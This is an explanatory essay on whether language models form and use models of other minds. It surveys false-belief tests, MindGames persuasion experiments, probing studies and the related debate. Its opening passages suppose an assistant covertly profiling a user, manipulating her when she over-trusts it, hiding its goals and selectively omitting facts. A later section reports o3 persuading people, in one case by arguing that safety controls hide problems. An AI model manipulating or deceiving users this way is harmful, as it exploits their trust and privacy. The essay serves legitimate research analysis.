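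To make such inferences reliably, an assistant would probably need to record a lot about a person, such as which advice she rejected, how long she hesitated and what she misunderstood. Someone reading these records could infer that she is ill or struggling at work, even if she never said so. An employer who provides the assistant might want to see them. The assistant would also learn about people who never agreed to use it, since it could learn from Grace's messages what Harold believes and wants.

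The same model could help a machine manipulate Grace. An assistant that can tell when she trusts it too much could warn her, or it could recommend an expensive product at that moment. A robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one hides it. A system could use model reconciliation to find the few facts that would make its plan look best to her, then leave out others she would have wanted to know. Language models can already persuade people without a lasting record of them, but a record would show which arguments had worked on a particular person before.

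Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that people and AI systems should be able to see and correct each other's models. They call this mutual theory of mind, and expect it to help when people and AI systems cooperate but warn that it could do harm when they compete. If the hospital robot's file contained the line "she expects me to get stuck at doors", the nurse could change it once she no longer expected that.

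This would protect her from some mistakes, but less so from misuse, because a correct entry can be as useful for manipulating her as for helping her. She also can't correct what the system doesn't show her, and a neural network may hold information about her that isn't in any readable file. Deleting the robot's model of her when the task ends would reduce the risk, but the robot would have to learn about her again the next day.

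## Do large language models form and use models of minds?

An AI assistant could keep a file that says Harold thinks the food truck is in the north lot. A large language model might also form a representation of his belief in its internal activity without anyone putting it there, but researchers can't simply read that representation as they could the file. To find out whether language models do this, researchers ask them questions about characters in stories, give them tasks that depend on changing what someone believes, and examine the models' internal activity while they work.

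### Story tests

Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them during training. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-old children do. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that such successes could be fragile. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original versions of many such stories, but when a change like this removed the false belief, it still answered as if the character held it.

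Adults also sometimes fail altered stories, according to a 2024 comparison by James Strachan and colleagues, cited in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). Models have done far worse on some stories, however. Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that combines events such as entering a room, moving an object and passing on a message, and searches for the combinations that models get wrong most often. On some of these, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0%. These are the worst cases the search found, and the models' accuracy on ordinary stories is much higher.

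In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) built similar stories without searching for hard ones. A model passed a task only if it correctly answered every question about where things were and what the characters believed. Four leading models from 2025 passed between 77% and 84% of the tasks that involved false beliefs, while Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, passed 10%. Newer models still do worse than people on some tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Fei and Zhao's test of what a character would do next.

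A high score may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a question such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" prompts the model to consider Sally's mind. Wagner and colleagues asked models to identify the order of belief that each question in two difficult tests was about. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so the hard part of the tests was working out the beliefs. The tests did not measure whether a model would consider someone's beliefs without such a prompt.

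Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024. In one of their stories, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. When asked about stories like this, GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time on whether the character knew the hidden fact, but only about 50% of the time on what the character would do next and about 15% of the time on whether the character had acted reasonably. It could apparently state that the shopper did not know about the mould and then reason as if she did.

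### MindGames: finding out what someone wants

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can plan with a model of another mind. In its game, MindGames, a player has to persuade a target to choose one of three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal can affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The player knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The player is not allowed to lie but can decide what to reveal.

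In the invented example below, the target values safety, speed and trust equally. It adds 1 point to a proposal's score for each improvement and subtracts 1 for each loss. The player wants the target to choose proposal A.

| Proposal | Effects the target knows | Effects it does not know | Score at first | Score after two facts | Score after all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None on safety or trust | Faster development | 0 | 1 | 1 |
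| B | None on safety | Faster development, more trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Faster development, none on trust | Less safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. The player can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Revealing only A's advantage would leave A and C tied, and the target would stay with C. Revealing everything would lead the target to choose B.

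The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but never volunteered anything. The player could see the target's knowledge and preferences from the start in one condition, and had to ask about them in the other.

A player who ignores the target and reveals effects at random will seldom win. With *n* random choices, which may include repeats, the probability of winning is:

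(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two facts that would spoil the plan. The second is the chance that both useful facts come up among the rest. The probability peaks at 7.5% when *n* = 6. Moore and colleagues used 10% as a more generous baseline.

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of its games when the target's knowledge and preferences were visible, while the 124 human participants won 22% of theirs. When players had to discover this information, people won 29% of games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which did not do significantly better than the baseline. Human results varied widely, with some participants never winning and others winning every game.

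The model o1-preview failed mainly because it did not ask enough questions. In its first message it revealed 2.3 effects on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People won more often as the conversation went on, from no wins after one message to 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions and ran 20 games with each version. A hint that the player might want to ask about the target's preferences did not raise o1-preview's score. But it won 60% of games after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when every turn required an explicit choice between asking a question and revealing a fact. It could therefore plan with the target's knowledge and preferences once it had them, but it did not reliably try to learn them. Trying to learn them resembles the first of Wagner and colleagues' two steps, deciding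 whether to think about another mind.

### MindGames with human targets

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with human targets. In the second experiment, the targets received preferences to act on and a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, they acted on their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won. The human results against the program come from the 2025 study.

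| Target | People, states visible | People, states hidden | o3, states visible | o3, states hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 22% | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| Person with assigned preferences | 35% | 34% | 66% | 51% |
| Person with their own preferences | 54% | 37% | 94% | 43% |

When o3 had to find out the target's knowledge and preferences, it did no better than chance at persuading the program. It persuaded human targets at least as well as human persuaders did, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences.

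The percentages for human targets are uncertain. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half the games in each of these experiments, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the preferences they had assigned or estimated. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

### Why persuasion does not require a model of the target

To find out how o3 persuaded people, Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the same messages. In the second experiment, where the target's preferences were hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets, but its messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted. It was therefore not winning by identifying which two facts the target needed.

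People can change their minds for many other reasons. Some targets volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, a person could side with the persuader as a favour, whereas the program always kept its first choice. In the third experiment, a persuader could also change what the target cared about. In one conversation, o3 appeared to argue that tight safety controls often hide problems. An argument like this might work on many people, so a persuader can use it without knowing anything about the target.

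However, this comparison does not show that o3 lacks a model of its targets. The messages that human persuaders sent in the same games would also have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, although people had won 29% of their games when they played against it. People who can plan with a model of another mind may not use one when an easier method works.

The evidence against o3 is its 6% score in the first experiment, which has more than one possible explanation. Moore and colleagues think o3 relies on associations between signs and outcomes, while people also understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have trouble planning over several steps, or may expect a conversation partner to be more cooperative than the program was. o3 scored 65% when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences, which suggests it is good at predicting how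 new information will change a choice. The newest model they tested dates from April 2025, so their results don't show whether the models of late 2026 would ask the right questions.

### Arranging what someone sees

Slater and colleagues tested a different kind of planning, in which a model changes characters' beliefs without talking to them, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is in the drawer. The model could put the clock in the cupboard while she watches, send her out, and then move the clock to the drawer. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved second-order beliefs.

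Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, which let them compare how models answer with how they act. The table covers the 440 tasks with false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

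The 40 human participants did significantly worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a visual interface, while the models worked in text. GPT-5's results varied more with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, so it may have relied partly on associations with particular words.

The four models were nearly equal at answering questions but very different at acting, so their question scores were a poor guide to how they would act. Even on individual tasks, GPT-5's wrong answers did little to predict whether it would achieve the goal. It succeeded in 82% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly and in 73% of those where it had made a mistake.

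GPT-5's success is consistent with o3's failure in MindGames. In its own test, GPT-5 controlled what every character saw, and the characters always did as they were told, so it never had to find out what anyone believed. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 adapted to its opponents in rock, paper, scissors, but those games did not test whether it would seek information either, because it saw its opponent's moves without having to ask. The planning tests suggest that by 2025 the best models could use information about minds well but were much less reliable at seeking it.

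### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, which they recalculate in a series of layers. In probing, researchers record these numbers while a model reads many stories. They then train a simple program, called a probe, to use the numbers to predict something about each story, such as whether a character's belief is true. If the probe predicts this accurately for stories it has not seen, the numbers contain that information.

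In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the probes could separately detect what the main character believed and what was true. In the story of Maxi's chocolate, this would mean distinguishing where Maxi thinks the chocolate is from where it really is.

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information that the probe detects. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers intervene on that representation, usually by running the model on two stories and copying part of its activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, that part of the activity helps to produce the answer.

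Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method on two Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. Their experiments indicate that the model works in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
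2. It stores the marks for the character and the container together with the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find that the answer is the second drink.
4. It looks back at the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from a second story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied activity from the middle layers of Llama-3-70B's run on this story into its run on the original. The model then answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The researchers had apparently copied the reference "first drink", and in the original story the first drink was beer. When they copied activity from later layers, after the model had retrieved the word, it answered "tea". These results are hard to explain if the model only recalls answers to familiar stories.

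If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model also retrieves information about Carla and uses it to answer questions about Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues analysed only two-character stories where the models had answered correctly, so they did not explain the models' mistakes.

### Is the mechanism specific to minds?

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models distinguish what someone believes from what is true, in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Suppose Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is red. In three models with 7 billion parameters each, they found that part of the model's activity held the cup's colour. Changing this part altered the model's answer about the real colour as readily as its answer about Anna's belief, so it is not specific to beliefs. Other activity, at the end of the question, determined whether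 the model answered with the real colour or the colour Anna believed the cup to be.

Sahin and colleagues found that part of the mechanism is not specific to reasoning about people. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The task is to identify where Alice would look for it. In a matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. A third task used Python code in which a variable either keeps a copy of a list as it was or changes whenever the original list changes.

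In Qwen2.5-14B, some components in the middle layers responded when a belief, photograph or copied Python list no longer matched the current state. Components in later layers then retrieved the old or the new answer. Sahin and colleagues measured how much each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, which move information between words, affected the answer. The heads' effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with their effects for Python lists and at 0.76 with their effects for photographs.

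They also measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs, and added this difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the answers towards the alternative location slightly more than adding the corresponding difference from the belief task did. The difference taken from the Python task had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer from beliefs to Python was much weaker, with only 36% of the effect of the Python task's own difference, so the mechanism is only partly shared.

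The human brain seems to have a part specialised for thinking about beliefs. The right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about out-of-date photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no such part in the models, but they were looking for a mechanism that the tasks had in common, so they do not rule one out.

A general mechanism can still represent a particular person's belief correctly. But a belief, unlike an out-of-date photograph, affects what a person does. Alice will drive to Elm Avenue because she believes the taco truck is there and she wants tacos. A useful model of her mind has to connect that belief with that desire, and perhaps with her annoyance when she finds the truck gone. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the models make these connections.

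### Representations of users and opponents

Language models also represent facts about their users. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes that could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of a version of Llama 2 during a conversation. Changing the corresponding activity changed the model's replies. This is a model of the user only in a limited sense, because none of these attributes is a belief or a goal.

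*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks for representations of opponents in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The models also played a form of poker and a game in which one player has to hide that he doesn't know a secret word.

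In four of five comparisons, probes predicted the hidden information more accurately than the models did when asked for it. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models know more about their opponents than they report. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on many games with the correct answers. The probes could also read an opponent's past moves from Llama's activity, so a probe might in effect have calculated how often the opponent chose A even if the model never did.

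Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the models' internal activity to suggest a different opponent. In the simplest game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss did no better than chance. One explanation is that the models make little use of what they have inferred. Another is that a probe can pick up a trace of the information that the model doesn't use, so changing it would have little effect.

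The models' play showed clearer problems. Llama often gave the best reply to the opponent's likely move a probability above 90% when that reply was listed first in the prompt, but a much lower probability when it was listed second. The models' internal estimates also responded less to new evidence as games went on. By the tenth round of the simplest game, the correlation between the changes in these estimates and the changes required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value.

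Sobotka and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the model's own estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy. They did not look for a representation of what the opponent thinks the model is holding, though this may also help predict how the opponent will bet.

### What a decodable belief proves

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains information about a belief. Intervening on that activity can show that it affects the answer, but Steele and colleagues warn that a successful intervention may also mislead. Researchers who search a large network may find a part that changes the answer when altered, even though the model does not normally use it. Steele and colleagues guarded against this by restricting the search and testing whether the parts they found had effects that the search had not selected for.

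Neither method shows that the model would use the same representation in a new situation. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent with related states, uniform across topics and used by the system. They meant these standards for a model's own beliefs, but the standards also help in judging its representations of other people's beliefs. The story experiments are good evidence of accuracy and use in simple cases. The evidence from games is weaker on both use and coherence, since the models' choices often did not follow from their estimates. We would not say that Grace had much of a model of Harold if she could report where he thinks the truck is but ignored this when she planned to meet him there.

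### Do the words "mental model" apply?

Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) that large language models do not form or use models of minds. In their view, language models reproduce statistical patterns in what people have written about minds, while human theory of mind comes from physical and emotional experience, such as playing peekaboo. They also object to testing AI systems in isolation with tasks from child psychology, and recommend studying how people and AI systems adapt to each other. They cite an experiment in which an AI agent's theory of mind made no significant difference to the performance of human–AI teams.

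Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Yin and colleagues accept that a system that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour could have theory of mind "in a narrow technical sense". This is close to the sense in which Premack and Woodruff introduced the term. Similarly, Craik considered Kelvin's tide predictor a model because of how it worked, though it had no experience of the sea. Yin and colleagues note that finding structured representations in a network doesn't prove it is conscious. Prakash and colleagues agree, and say their own findings are not evidence of sentience. Better scores or new probes will not persuade someone who thinks a mental model requires experience.

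The claim that language models only match patterns is easier to test. In its simplest version, a model has memorised false belief stories and their answers. The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found counts against this version, because the same components also handled Python variables. But o3 failed to find out what its target wanted, as we would expect if it had learned how conversations about minds usually go but had no model of the particular mind it was dealing with.

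A new version of MindGames could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could tell a current language model some of what the target knows and wants, and vary what they leave out. If it has a mental model of the target, it should ask about exactly the missing parts and stop when it knows enough to win. Researchers could also make the target more talkative, to check whether a language model that fails is only confused because the original target is unusually unhelpful.

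Interventions could test whether a representation has the wider effects that a belief should have. If researchers change a model's representation of where Alice thinks the truck is, its predictions of where she will drive, what she will tell a friend and what would surprise her should all change together. Its answers about the truck's real location and about Bob's beliefs should stay the same. If only its answer to one familiar question changes, the model has probably learned an association with that question. Sahin and colleagues recommend using at least three possible locations, or several characters with different beliefs, because with only two locations it is hard to tell whether a representation refers to Alice's belief or reflects a general bias towards the truck's old location.

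Language models could also take a version of the test in which apes used their own experience of a see-through barrier to predict what someone else could see. Researchers could write stories about an invented creature that perceives only objects that are humming, in which objects start and stop humming as they move. A model that understood how perception leads to belief, and belief to action, should be able to work out where the creature will look for an object, while one that had learned only what people usually know after leaving a room would make mistakes.
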